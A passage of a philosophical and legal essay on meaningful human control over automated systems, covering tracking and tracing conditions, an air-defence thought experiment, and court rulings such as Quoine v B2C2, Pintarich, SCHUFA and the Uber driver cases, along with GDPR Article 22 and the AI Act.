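To test for responsiveness, one keeps the mechanism the same and varies the reasons. Fischer and Ravizza set different standards for recognising reasons and for reacting to them. The mechanism must recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern, including some moral reasons. A man who would see a 100-euro fine as a reason not to park somewhere, but not a 1,000-euro fine, fails this standard. For reacting, they required only that in some possible situation the mechanism would lead the person to act differently because there was sufficient reason to. They set this standard low because weak-willed people, who see what they should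 do but don't do it, are still responsible.

It may be too weak a condition to require only that a person would react to at least one reason. Alfred Mele described an agoraphobic man who would leave his house only if it were on fire. He meets this condition, although he hardly seems responsible for missing his daughter's wedding next door. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require more. The person must be able to recognise strong reasons and act on them in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances.

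The variations only show what the mechanism that actually operated was like, much as one can call a glass fragile without dropping it. They don't imply that the person could have brought about those other circumstances.

The second condition, ownership, depends on the person's history. A person makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it. She must see that her choices affect the world and that others may fairly respond to her for those effects, with the resentment or gratitude that P. F. Strawson made central to responsibility. She must also base both views on her evidence. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin, for example, is still responsible for the outcome. But someone who has been brainwashed or subliminally persuaded has good reason not to regard what moved her as her own.

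Pereboom's best-known argument is against theories of this kind. He imagines a man named Plum, who commits a murder after reasoning in a way that meets all the compatibilist conditions. In the first version, neuroscientists steer his reasoning from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him at birth. In the third, his community trained him rigorously as a child, and in the fourth, he is an ordinary person in a deterministic world. Pereboom challenges compatibilists to say where in the series Plum becomes responsible, and why. Fischer and Ravizza can appeal to ownership to exclude the first version, but the case that matters for soldiers, rigorous training, is much harder to classify.

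Fischer and Ravizza also considered failures to act. In their example, John sees a child drowning and can't be bothered to swim out. He doesn't know that sharks in the water would have stopped him from reaching the child. They judged John responsible for not trying, but not for failing to save the child, since no movement of his would have saved it. A hidden obstacle can therefore affect the responsibility of someone who stands by more than that of someone who acts. An officer who decides against a veto that a broken wire would have blocked resembles John, while the officer with the hidden timer resembles Jones.

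### From a person's mind to a system

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers of technology at Delft, took up this theory because the debate on weapons had no detailed account of meaningful human control. They argued that a person whose intentional actions contribute to an outcome may still lack meaningful control over it if that person cannot respond appropriately in the circumstances or does not know what the machine can do.

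Their main idea was to treat the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act. They drew on philosophers such as Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argue that a mind can extend into the tools a person uses. They then turned responsiveness and ownership into two conditions that engineers could design for, and they call both necessary.

The tracking condition is that a decision-making system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". This applies however many devices and layers of software separate a person from the final effect. The tracing condition is that at least one human being, among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, meets both of these requirements:

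- She understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- She understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold her to account, given those effects and her role.

The term "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick held that a person knows something only if it is true, she believes it, and she would not have believed it if it had been false. Suppose a commander relies on a sensor to detect whether there are children near a target. The sensor tracks their presence if it would report children when there were some and would not report them when there were none. For a weapon to be under meaningful human control, its behaviour must also change when the facts give the relevant people a reason to change it.

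A system can get the right answers and still fail because it responds to the wrong features. One image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies very well, but researchers found that it was responding to the snow behind the wolves and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's military example is Goalkeeper, a ship's defensive gun, which they say classified an incoming Argentine missile as friendly in the Falklands War. This history is doubtful, because the Royal Navy fitted Goalkeeper to its ships only after that war. The point still holds, because commanders want to destroy hostile missiles, and a system that responds to a missile's make is not responding to whether it is hostile.

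The word "tracing" comes from cases like the drunk driver's. He can't control his car at the moment of the crash, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink when he knew he would drive. With machines, responsibility can trace back to someone other than the operator. A pilot has a duty to check beforehand that the cockpit will let him do what he should. If he skips the check, he may be to blame for being unable to avoid a collision later. But he has to rely on engineers and inspectors, and if they failed in their part, responsibility may lie with them.

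In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, the mechanism is one person's mind, and that person recognises the reasons, reacts to them and owns the mechanism. In a missile battery, these roles are divided. The reasons may come from a legislature, a radar detects, a launcher reacts, and an engineer in another country may be the only one who understands the whole. The machinery doesn't need to understand the reasons, only to behave as they require. The original theory was about whether a particular person was responsible, while tracking is about whether the whole system responds to human reasons, so a finding about the system does not by itself show that anyone in it is responsible.

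The comparison with an extended mind is also weaker here than it looks. A forgetful man's notebook may well be part of how he remembers, because he wrote it and consults it all day, but an officer who finds a battery in automatic mode at the start of her shift has no such history with it.

Tracing can fail even when everyone is competent at their own job and means well. In one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's examples, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven see a responsibility gap here because tracing requires at least one person who both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use.

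### Automated cars

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also applied the two conditions to automated driving. They first settled whose reasons count. The car should obey all the traffic rules set by public authorities and some of the unwritten conventions among road users, but it need not follow one driver's peculiar interpretation of them. The standard depends on the setting, so the car is not expected to comply with the laws of war.

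Tracking can improve without any change to the car. If a vehicle can't deal safely with cyclists and pedestrians, a city can give it a separate lane away from them. Tracing requires finding out what drivers actually do. With assisted cruise control, a manufacturer may expect the driver to watch the road and take over when needed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want evidence that ordinary drivers are able and motivated to do this, and new training and licences if they are not.

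In 2016 a driver died when his car, in autonomous mode, misclassified a large white truck as sky. The car did not respond to an obvious reason to brake, so it failed the tracking condition. If the engineers counted on the driver to notice such things, while he counted on the car, then the tracing condition was not met either, even if the manual said that the driver remained responsible.

Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later proposed a way to handle conflicting reasons, which Kozlovski (2025) describes in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*. They arrange reasons on a scale from proximal ones, such as wanting to steer by hand now, to distal ones, such as wanting to get home safely. The car follows the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. In their example, Lucy takes the wheel and the car lets her. When she fails to slow down for an obstruction,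 the car takes control back, because her wish to drive now conflicts with safety, a more distal reason.

### Whose reasons, and which ones

Tracking is about "relevant" reasons, but the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2022 that this could mean either motivating or normative reasons. A motivating reason is what actually moves someone, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. A man who takes an umbrella because he wrongly believes it will rain has only a motivating reason. As Kozlovski reports, Veluwenkamp held that tracking must concern normative reasons. The addict responds to his craving, which is a motivating reason, but can't respond to the good reasons for stopping. If tracking is to inherit its appeal from theories of responsibility, it has to be about normative reasons.

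Veluwenkamp also argued that some moral theories, such as classical utilitarianism, imply that everyone has the same moral reasons. If such a theory is right, a car cannot track the engineer's moral reasons without also tracking the driver's, so tracking cannot help to identify who is responsible. He thought the best solution was to use tracing for that instead.

His reading creates a problem for Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example of a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack. They say the weapon satisfies tracking because it responds to her reasons, although they are bad. They need this result because she is plainly in control. If only good reasons count, the weapon fails to track and so is not under meaningful human control, even though it does exactly what she wants.

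Kozlovski doubts that machines should always ignore bad reasons. A car may rightly refuse to run over a neighbour's flower bed. But if a gambling addict asks it to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund, it is much less clear that the car should refuse. Some designers would list in advance the moral limits the car must obey, without restricting the choice of destination.

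Kozlovski's own objection is that reasons sometimes do not settle a choice, even when everyone agrees on which reasons count. He uses Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither career need be better, and they are not equally good either. If they were, a slightly higher salary in law would tip the balance, and often it would not. Kozlovski thinks such cases are common. An officer facing a mutiny can negotiate or punish, and no calculation will identify one correct response. Assigning every reason a number would produce an answer, but the unit of measurement would be invented.

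He argues that this also makes tracing harder. Suppose a program recommends patient A for an organ when the reasons equally permit choosing patient B. The doctor may be able to say that A is younger. That explains why A was an acceptable choice, but not why A was chosen over B, which is what B's family will ask. She may also hesitate to overrule the program because she can't point to a mistake.

A defender can partly answer this by saying that tracking need not require a uniquely best output. A system could satisfy it by staying within the range that the reasons allow, provided that a person decides what to do inside that range. On tracing, Kozlovski himself quotes Santoni de Sio's view that explaining an algorithm is neither necessary nor sufficient for closing responsibility gaps. But the defence works only if someone makes the remaining choice, and in many systems that choice is left to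 a default setting. An air-defence battery, for example, has a default threshold for labelling a track as a missile. A lower threshold protects the base better but puts friendly aircraft in more danger. Reasonable commanders could set it at different points, so someone has to choose the point and be able to defend it.

### A system under control and a person who can do nothing

A system can meet both the tracking and tracing conditions even when its operator has no working controls or no information. It can satisfy tracking by responding to the reasons of designers or legislators, and tracing requires only one suitable person somewhere in the chain.

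Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven largely accept this. They reject the view that someone must make a decision close in time to each attack, because a person can control an effect without being near it. But they require that users check whether the system lets them do what they ought to do, that designers make this check possible, and that there always be people able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes. They call their conditions necessary, so there may be others. Even so, the fact that a battery is under meaningful human control does not establish whether the officer beside it controls anything.

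Wood, who defends weapons that operate without supervision, thinks instead that tracking demands too much. He gives the example of his office thermostat, which keeps the room at the temperature he sets but doesn't respond to the fact that a colleague with a medical condition is coming and needs it warmer. If the colleague falls ill, Wood says, the thermostat was still under his control and he was forgetful. He adds that nothing in international law requires weapons to track reasons.

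The two accounts are closer than this suggests. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's "system" includes the device, people and surroundings, so a thermostat together with an attentive owner can track the colleague's needs. Wood's advice to keep an anti-tank weapon away from farmland serves the same purpose as their separate lane for automated cars. They still disagree about the forgetful owner. Wood says the owner had control and used it badly, while on their account the system as a whole did not respond to a relevant reason. Wood's description seems better for deciding whether to blame the owner, and theirs for deciding what to fix.

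Engineers have made some progress in applying the conditions, though mostly in theory. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) finds that the concept still lacks explicit guidelines for practice. He describes a method that he and colleagues published in 2024 for scoring the tracing condition in automated driving. It divides the system into driver, vehicle and traffic environment, and estimates how far each person involved could exert meaningful control. His 2025 framework extends this approach to other fields. The four steps used to develop it, from literature review to final framework, did not include a trial on a working system. Nobody has yet identified a score above which accidents are rarer or responsibility is clearer.

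### The officer and the battery

Suppose that the officer believed the track was a missile and let the countdown run. Whether she had guidance control depends on what she would have done if a good reason to veto had reached her. If she would have hit the veto on hearing by radio that the aircraft was friendly, she was responsive to reasons, even though no such message came. Fischer and Ravizza treat knowledge as a separate condition of responsibility, so this responsiveness alone does not make her blameworthy. If she had no way to check the track in 15 seconds, her ignorance excuses her.

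If she would also have done nothing in response to the warning, either because her training had made inaction automatic or because she had frozen, she lacked guidance control during the countdown. An investigator then has to look for responsibility in earlier events, as with the drunk driver, and will probably trace it to whoever trained her.

Whether she pressed "confirm" or only failed to veto matters less here than on the intention-based account. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say in a footnote that Goalkeeper and the Patriot missile system are arguably not fully autonomous, because a human has to act before they fire. But they also give pressing a button by reflex when a light comes on as an example of presence without control. Having to press a key affects how one classifies the battery, but it improves control only if it leads someone to look at the track.

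One wrong label proves little about tracking, since no system is perfect. An investigator should replay recordings of friendly aircraft through the software, including some that flew fast and low towards the base. If it labels most of the fast, low flights as missiles, it was responding to speed and heading, just as the classifier responded to snow. It would also be worth showing other officers the same label in a simulator, with a radio warning halfway through the countdown, to see how many veto.

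Tracing requires the investigator to find one person who knew how often the label was wrong and knew they would have to answer for the result. The commander may be that person, if he had read the error reports and approved the 15 seconds himself. If the engineers had the reports and the commander had only the brochure, there was no such person, and the battery was not under meaningful human control, even with a working veto and an officer watching the screen.

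The case as described leaves these facts open, but in it the officer was trained to trust the label. She was the only part of the system that might have responded to a reason the software missed. Unless her trainers had good evidence that the label was reliable for friendly aircraft, they made the battery less responsive to reasons, even though a human remained on the loop.

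## How law decides whose act a machine's output is

Courts must decide who is responsible for a death or financial loss whether or not philosophers agree about agency. Lawyers therefore use a rough working idea of an agent, which varies with the kind of case. For example, an officer may have committed no crime by allowing a battery to fire, even though her government owes compensation for the same shot.

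### The voluntary act and the guilty mind

Criminal lawyers usually look for a voluntary act and a state of mind. The American Law Institute published the Model Penal Code in 1962 for state legislatures to borrow from. Under section 2.01, a person is guilty of an offence only if her conduct included a voluntary act or a failure to do something she was physically able to do.

The Code lists movements that are not voluntary but doesn't explain what makes an act voluntary. The list covers reflexes and convulsions, movements during sleep or unconsciousness, conduct under hypnosis, and anything else that does not come from the person's effort or determination, "either conscious or habitual". A man who opens a window at a hypnotist's suggestion is therefore exempt, although on Davidson's account he acts. But habitual movements count as voluntary, so an officer drilled to press a key whenever a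 label turns red can't argue that the drill made her keypress involuntary.

Failing to act is a crime only if the definition of the offence says so or the law imposes a duty to act. A stranger who watches a child drown commits no crime in most American states, but the child's father or a lifeguard may be committing one. In Fischer and Ravizza's example, John couldn't be bothered to swim out, and he might be blameworthy but still face no charge.

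The Model Penal Code grades four states of mind, from most to least serious: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Someone acts recklessly if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently if she should have been aware of it. Anscombe's pumper, who notices that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping for his wages, does not poison the household intentionally by her test, but under the Code he kills knowingly, which is enough for murder.

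Criminal law presumes free will and then lists excuses. The Model Penal Code excuses a defendant if mental disease or defect left her without substantial capacity to appreciate that her conduct was wrong or to conform it to the law. This test resembles guidance control, which also has separate conditions for recognising reasons and reacting to them. The Code also excuses someone who gave in to a threat of unlawful force that a person of reasonable firmness could not have resisted. Determinism is not one of the excuses, and a defendant gains nothing by proving that earlier causes fixed what she did, because the same would be true of the judge.

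### Rules need someone who can break them

In *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency*, the legal philosopher William Lucy (2024) argues that lawmakers have to assume people can understand a rule, deliberate about it and adjust their conduct. Otherwise it would make no sense to publish a rule, attach a penalty and expect people to take both into account. It would be silly for Lucy to order the trees in his garden to drop their leaves on 14 October, because trees can't follow orders, and just as silly to require people to hover above the ground for eight hours a day, because they couldn't comply.

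People who can follow a rule can usually break it too. Lucy contrasts law with "technological management", Roger Brownsword's term for designing products and places, or automating processes, so that unwanted conduct can't occur. To slow traffic, a legislature can set a speed limit, publicise it and fine drivers who exceed it. Engineers can instead build cars that can't exceed the limit, so that drivers comply without having to know there is one.

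Lucy's notion of agency is deliberately undemanding. An agent is aware of the world, deliberates about how to deal with it and has some control over how she does so. Frankfurt's wanton, who has no view about which of his desires should move him, is an agent in this sense, and so are many animals.

Lucy then imagines a country that replaces its contract, tort, trust and land law with machinery. Contracts execute themselves on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger that is hard to alter. Virtual fences enforce property boundaries, and nobody can contest the digital land register. Infallible cars and robot surgeons cause no injuries to sue over. Lucy thinks there is less agency in this country, even if everything else about it stays the same, because people no longer decide whether to keep a contract or how carefully to drive.

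One reply is that people would use the time they saved for something better. Lucy accepts that they might, but he doubts it, given how little respect technology companies have shown for their users' agency so far. Another reply is that the agency has only moved from people to machines. He partly concedes this, since on his thin notion of agency even a program that turns on the heating when the temperature drops has agency of a kind. But he denies that the exchange is even, because people matter for their own sake and tools only for their use.

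Talk of more or less agency assumes that someone could count it, and Lucy adapts a method that Hillel Steiner and Ian Carter developed for measuring freedom. Steiner divides the number of actions a person is free to do by the number she is either free or unfree to do:

freedom = F / (F + U)

Here F stands for the actions open to her and U for those that other people have closed off. Natural obstacles don't count. To keep the numbers from growing too large, Carter counts a bodily movement and its results as one action, much as Davidson did, but includes only results that could have been foreseen. He also counts kinds of action, such as buying a book, rather than every possible purchase, and he counts only actions that could all happen together.

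In Lucy's example, one person can walk down a street, take a glass of orange juice from someone's premises and walk away. A second person can walk down the street and walk away, but a virtual fence keeps her from the juice. Counting only these three actions, the first person scores 3/3 and the second 2/3, so the second has one fewer opportunity for agency.

Lucy claims only that such a count is possible in principle. It would give equal weight to losing the chance to steal juice and losing the chance to challenge a wrong entry in the land register, though only the second loss seems worth worrying about. If a car can't speed, a pedestrian it would have killed keeps all her options, but Lucy excludes such gains by holding everything else fixed. Carter's method also leaves out refraining, because refraining has no definite place in space and time. Lucy accepts that people exercise agency when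 they refrain, so the count would miss the agency of an officer who deliberately holds back from a veto.

His point about rules is more persuasive than the arithmetic. Suppose engineers fit the battery with a lock that stops it from firing at any aircraft transmitting a valid friendly code. The officer loses an option, and hardly anyone would regret that. But no court could then ask whether she had obeyed the rule against firing at such aircraft, because she could not have broken it.

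### Contracts that nobody considered

Programs already make contracts with each other, as in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market-maker, a trader who keeps a market going by constantly offering to buy and sell. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but overlooked the changes this required to its own trading program. The program could no longer fetch prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders to trade between bitcoin and ether, another cryptocurrency. The existing offers dwindled over the next six days.

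B2C2 traded on the exchange with a program that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had largely designed. The program based its prices on other traders' offers. Boonen had given it a fallback price so that it wouldn't stall if it found too few offers. That price was 10 bitcoin for one ether, when the market price was about 0.04.

On 19 April the exchange's software calculated that two customers might be unable to repay ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. By then that was B2C2's fallback price, about 250 times the market rate. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

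No human had considered any of the 13 trades, but the judges still treated them as contracts between B2C2 and the two customers. Quoine argued that the customers had been mistaken, because they believed they would buy at roughly the market price. Such a mistake can free a party from a contract if the other side knew about it. B2C2's program had no knowledge in the relevant sense, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge to examine.

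The trial judge looked to the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen, when he wrote the program. The judge relied on the program being deterministic, meaning that it always gave the same output for the same input. Quoine wanted him to imagine that the traders had met on the floor of an exchange on the day of the trades, but he thought this artificial because they had chosen to trade through algorithms. Boonen had started with a much higher fallback price and reduced it first to 50 and then to 10. The judge accepted that Boonen had mainly wanted to keep the program running and had not seen a real possibility of anyone trading at that price. He called the programming opportunistic but not sinister.

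On appeal, four of the five judges upheld the finding that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2, as Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports. But they modified the test. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, a court should ask whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept the program's offer, and whether he acted to take advantage of that. They extended the relevant period to run from the programming until the contract is made, so a programmer who learns of a fault and leaves the program running can no longer rely on having been innocent when he wrote it.

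The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have concluded from the prices, and he thought such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

Mance's approach gives what many people would call the fairer result, but it attributes to B2C2 a thought that nobody there had at the time. The majority considered only what a real person knew, so a trader may do better by not watching. Their approach also fits deterministic programs best. If a program revises its own rules, a court will learn much less about its offers from its programmer's beliefs.

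### A letter that nobody decided to send

The machine in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) was a letter template. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about 1.16 million Australian dollars, including about $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. Ian Celantano, the official who handled the request, discussed it with Pintarich by telephone. Celantano's notes say that Pintarich was to pay the tax while the office considered the request. Pintarich remembered Celantano saying that if he paid by February, "it will all be over and done with".

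Celantano typed some details into a template, and the system produced a letter, which he did not read before it went out. The office agreed in the letter to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, "inclusive of" an estimated interest charge. Pintarich took the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office later told him that he still owed most of the interest.

Justices Moshinsky and Derrington agreed with Pintarich that the letter's natural meaning was that the payment would settle the whole debt, but they ruled against him. They held that to decide to waive the interest, someone had to reach that conclusion through a mental process and then express it in an outward act. Celantano had concluded that Pintarich could have more time to pay, but he had reached no conclusion about the interest, and he wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to waive so much. The two judges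 accepted that the result might seem unfair, but they thought the situation was unlikely to arise very often.

Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether Celantano was acting within the normal practices of the office, and whether people outside it would take the letter for a decision. A tax demand from a dog catcher would fail that test, but Celantano had the authority and was doing his job. If he had dictated a letter and signed a faulty copy without checking it, nobody would have let the office disown it. Kerr also doubted that such cases would stay rare, because agencies were leaving more decisions to automated systems.

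His view resembles Davidson's account of the man who empties a cup of coffee thinking it is tea. Celantano meant to send a letter, and the letter said that Pintarich's debt was settled, so Celantano told Pintarich this, though unintentionally. The majority can reply that telling someone about a decision is different from making one. They did not rule that agencies are never bound by what their computers send out. Pintarich also tried to argue that the letter bound the office as a contract or as a promise he had relied on, but he did so too late for the court to consider it. Parliament can also provide that a computer's output counts as an agency's decision, and Kerr pointed to an Australian statute on business names that does so.

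B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract over trades that nobody had considered, although the trial judge refused to order Quoine to carry them out and left the damages to be assessed later. The tax office, however, was not bound by a letter it had sent without anyone considering it. The results differ partly because contract law generally binds people to what they appear to agree to, and courts examine what they were thinking mainly when someone wants to get out of the contract. The majority in Pintarich treated the official's thinking as necessary to exercising the power at all. But an official who had read and approved the letter would have bound the office, so the office benefited from his failure to read it. Kerr has the stronger argument, especially for an agency that sends thousands of such letters. Other rules require a human to take a real part in certain decisions.

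### "The AI did it"

A defendant might also claim that the machine itself was the agent. Some AI developers have tried this defence, according to the law firm Baker Botts, but California has barred it since January 1, 2026. Under AB 316, codified as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025), Krell, the bill's author, refers to cases in which she says AI coaxed children into harming themselves.

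In Davidson's example, Jones got Smith to shoot Clifford, and Smith was the one who shot him. AB 316 prevents a company from arguing that its software, like Smith, was the one that acted. The California Legislature (2025) summarised the existing liability rule in its analysis of the bill, which says that people are responsible for their wilful acts and for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care. AB 316 does not itself make the company liable, so a plaintiff still has to show that the company is liable under a rule of that kind.

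Defendants can also still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. According to a machine-generated summary awaiting review in AGORA, a database of AI laws, they may point to the fault of others too, which matters when a driver and a carmaker blame each other. So a company can argue that nobody could have foreseen what its chatbot would produce, but not that the chatbot acted on its own. These arguments are similar enough that judges will probably have to work out how to tell them apart.

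### Answering for acts that nobody intended

Murder, theft, fraud and most war crimes depend on what someone knew or intended, but large parts of the law impose liability without requiring knowledge or intent. Under strict liability, the keeper of a tiger pays for the damage when it escapes, however good the cage was, and in many countries the maker of a defective product is similarly liable. An employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. This rule is hard to apply to software because it normally requires that an employee did something wrong, and a program is not an employee.

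States are responsible for even more. Under the articles on state responsibility that the United Nations' International Law Commission completed in 2001, what a soldier does in her official capacity is an act of her state, even if she exceeded her authority or disobeyed orders, and whether or not any official wanted the result.

The law of armed conflict combines both approaches. It binds states, but many of its duties require someone to think. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, for instance, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. Lewis and Sweeney, in *Exercising Cognitive Agency* (Harvard, 2025), explain why this law addresses natural persons. A sensor can supply evidence about the target, but it can't owe the duty to verify or be tried for neglecting it.

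It is less clear how much thinking the duty requires. Taylor Woodcock, writing for the Asser Institute (2021), asked whether commanders might breach this law if algorithms shape what they see so heavily that they can no longer make free and informed decisions. She also asked whether the law requires human reasoning at all, or only the right result. She left both questions open, and they matter for every officer who sees little more than a label on a screen.

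### What a court would ask about the officer

If the officer pressed "confirm", a prosecutor could easily show a voluntary act, unless her finger slipped. If she only failed to veto the launch, the prosecutor would need to show that she had a duty to stop mistaken launches and was physically able to do so. Her orders would probably establish the duty, but if she froze, her lawyer would dispute that she was able to act.

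Her state of mind is harder to judge. She took the track for a missile, so she did not knowingly kill the crew of a friendly aircraft. The prosecutor would have to argue recklessness or negligence, and would ask whether she had heard of earlier wrong labels and what a reasonable officer with her training would have done in 15 seconds. Her training helps her case because her instructors taught her to trust the label, though it may not help the instructors themselves.

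The law of armed conflict mainly protects civilians and people who are no longer taking part in the fighting, so it would matter most if the aircraft was an airliner. If it was a friendly military aircraft, the military law of the officer's own country would chiefly apply.

An inquiry that borrowed the approach in Quoine would examine what the people who set the battery's criteria knew by the moment of launch, including anything they had learned from error reports that arrived after the software was installed. Under the majority's test in Pintarich, the inquiry would also have to establish whether the officer reached any conclusion about the track. If she pressed the key without considering the track, there may have been no decision to fire, even though she fired the missiles. Kerr would presumably say that she did decide, because she had the authority to fire and pressed the launch key.

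If the aircraft belonged to an ally, the ally's government could treat the shot as an act of the officer's state without first settling any of this. It would still have to show that the shot breached an obligation that the officer's state owed it.

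## How law tests whether a human took a real part in a decision

The Australian tax office was not bound by its own letter because its official had not read it. Under European data protection law, an organisation is usually worse off if nobody thought about a decision, because it needs special grounds to let software alone decide something important about a person. It can avoid that restriction by having an employee take the decision, so companies have good reason to claim that a human was involved, and courts have had to look at what the human did.

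### Article 22 of the GDPR

The restriction is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016. Verfassungsblog (2023) lists three conditions for it to apply: there must be a decision about an individual, the decision must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects for her or affect her significantly. Refusing someone credit is a standard example.

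An organisation may make a decision that meets all three conditions only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

Article 22 covers only decisions that are "solely" automated. Read literally, that would let a company avoid the article by having an employee click to approve each decision. The Article 29 Working Party, which then brought together the EU's national privacy regulators, rejected that reading in its *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* (2018) and warned companies against "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies the machine's output without influencing the result, the decision still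 counts as solely automated. For human review to count, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Britain, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU, wrote a similar test into a statute in 2025. Under that statute, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it.

The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025. One change would let a company claim that an automated decision is necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. According to White & Case's *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules*, the proposal was part of a wider package that also included amendments to the EU's AI Act. The two parts then "diverged sharply", according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Negotiators agreed on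 the AI amendments in May 2026, but the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 21 May, was still only a compromise draft of the GDPR changes. Article 22 therefore still had its 2016 wording at that point.

### A credit score that was already the decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that gives lenders a score for how likely someone is to repay. According to TLT's *SCHUFA case*, a bank refused a loan to a woman known as OQ on the basis of her score, and she asked SCHUFA to erase data about her and explain how it had reached the score. SCHUFA described its method in outline but kept the weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and the lenders made the decisions.

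If SCHUFA was right about that, it had made no decision and Article 22 did not apply to it. The dispute reached the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), which ruled on it in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). According to the German court that referred the case, lenders drew "strongly" on the score, and a low one led to a refusal "in almost all cases". The CJEU judges relied on this description and concluded that calculating the score was itself the automated decision. As Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* points out, it made no difference that bank staff might have been involved, since they followed the score nearly every time.

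The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If the bank alone had counted as the decision-maker, OQ could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not have given her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. The judges settled an old argument about the phrase "right not to be subject to". According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, they read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

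The judgment makes it harder to pass off an automated decision as a clerk's, but it relies on how often clerks follow the score, which doesn't show whether they review the applications. Suppose that clerks at two banks each refuse 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores. One reads each applicant's accounts and usually finds that the score was right, while the other never opens the file. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to look at files in which the score was plainly wrong, for example because the agency had confused two people with the same name.

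The CJEU didn't do this and didn't need to, because its job was to interpret the GDPR on the facts the German court supplied. But its ruling depends on what lenders usually do, and the CJEU made no finding about what anyone at the bank thought about OQ.

### What Uber's reviewers did

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more closely at the human part in a decision. Uber's systems had flagged several drivers for suspected fraud, and Uber had closed their accounts. WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that the drivers lost a significant part of their income and that there had been no personal contact. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* adds that Uber's messages to three of the four drivers gave no specific details of what they had done wrong, and that Uber called the decisions final.

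Uber replied that humans had made the decisions. It said that trained staff investigated the accounts its software flagged, and that two of them had to agree before it closed an account. A lower court had accepted this in 2021. On paper, requiring two reviewers to agree looks better than the arrangement at many banks.

The appeal judges rejected it. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, they found on the facts that the reviews were only symbolic. They also refused to let Uber withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions on the grounds of trade secrets.

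The lack of contact with the drivers explains much of this result. A driver may have an innocent reason for a suspicious pattern of trips, and reviewers who never ask him can only check the software's flag against more of the company's data. Uber's staff may have studied that data carefully, but Uber could show what they had looked at and how often they had cleared someone, so it was reasonable to expect it to do so.

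The drivers won but did not get an explanation straight away. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had still not complied in the case of two of them. The drivers' union, ADCU, reported the penalties in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*.

EU lawmakers have since gone further with a 2024 directive on platform work, which member states must implement by 2 December 2026. It requires a human to make any decision to close a worker's account. It also protects the people who oversee the software from being dismissed or disciplined for doing that job. This protection matters because reviewers who expect to be punished for disagreeing with the software have much less power than their job descriptions suggest.

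### Article 14 of the AI Act

Both courts ruled on decisions that had already harmed someone. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies earlier, specifying what manufacturers must enable the person overseeing a high-risk system to do. These systems include software that assesses people's creditworthiness or helps decide whether to end their employment, so systems like SCHUFA's and Uber's would probably count. The Act exempts military systems.

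Under the first paragraph, manufacturers must design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The second paragraph states that the purpose of this oversight is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The third requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The manufacturer can build the necessary measures into the system, specify ones for the customer to carry out, or do both.

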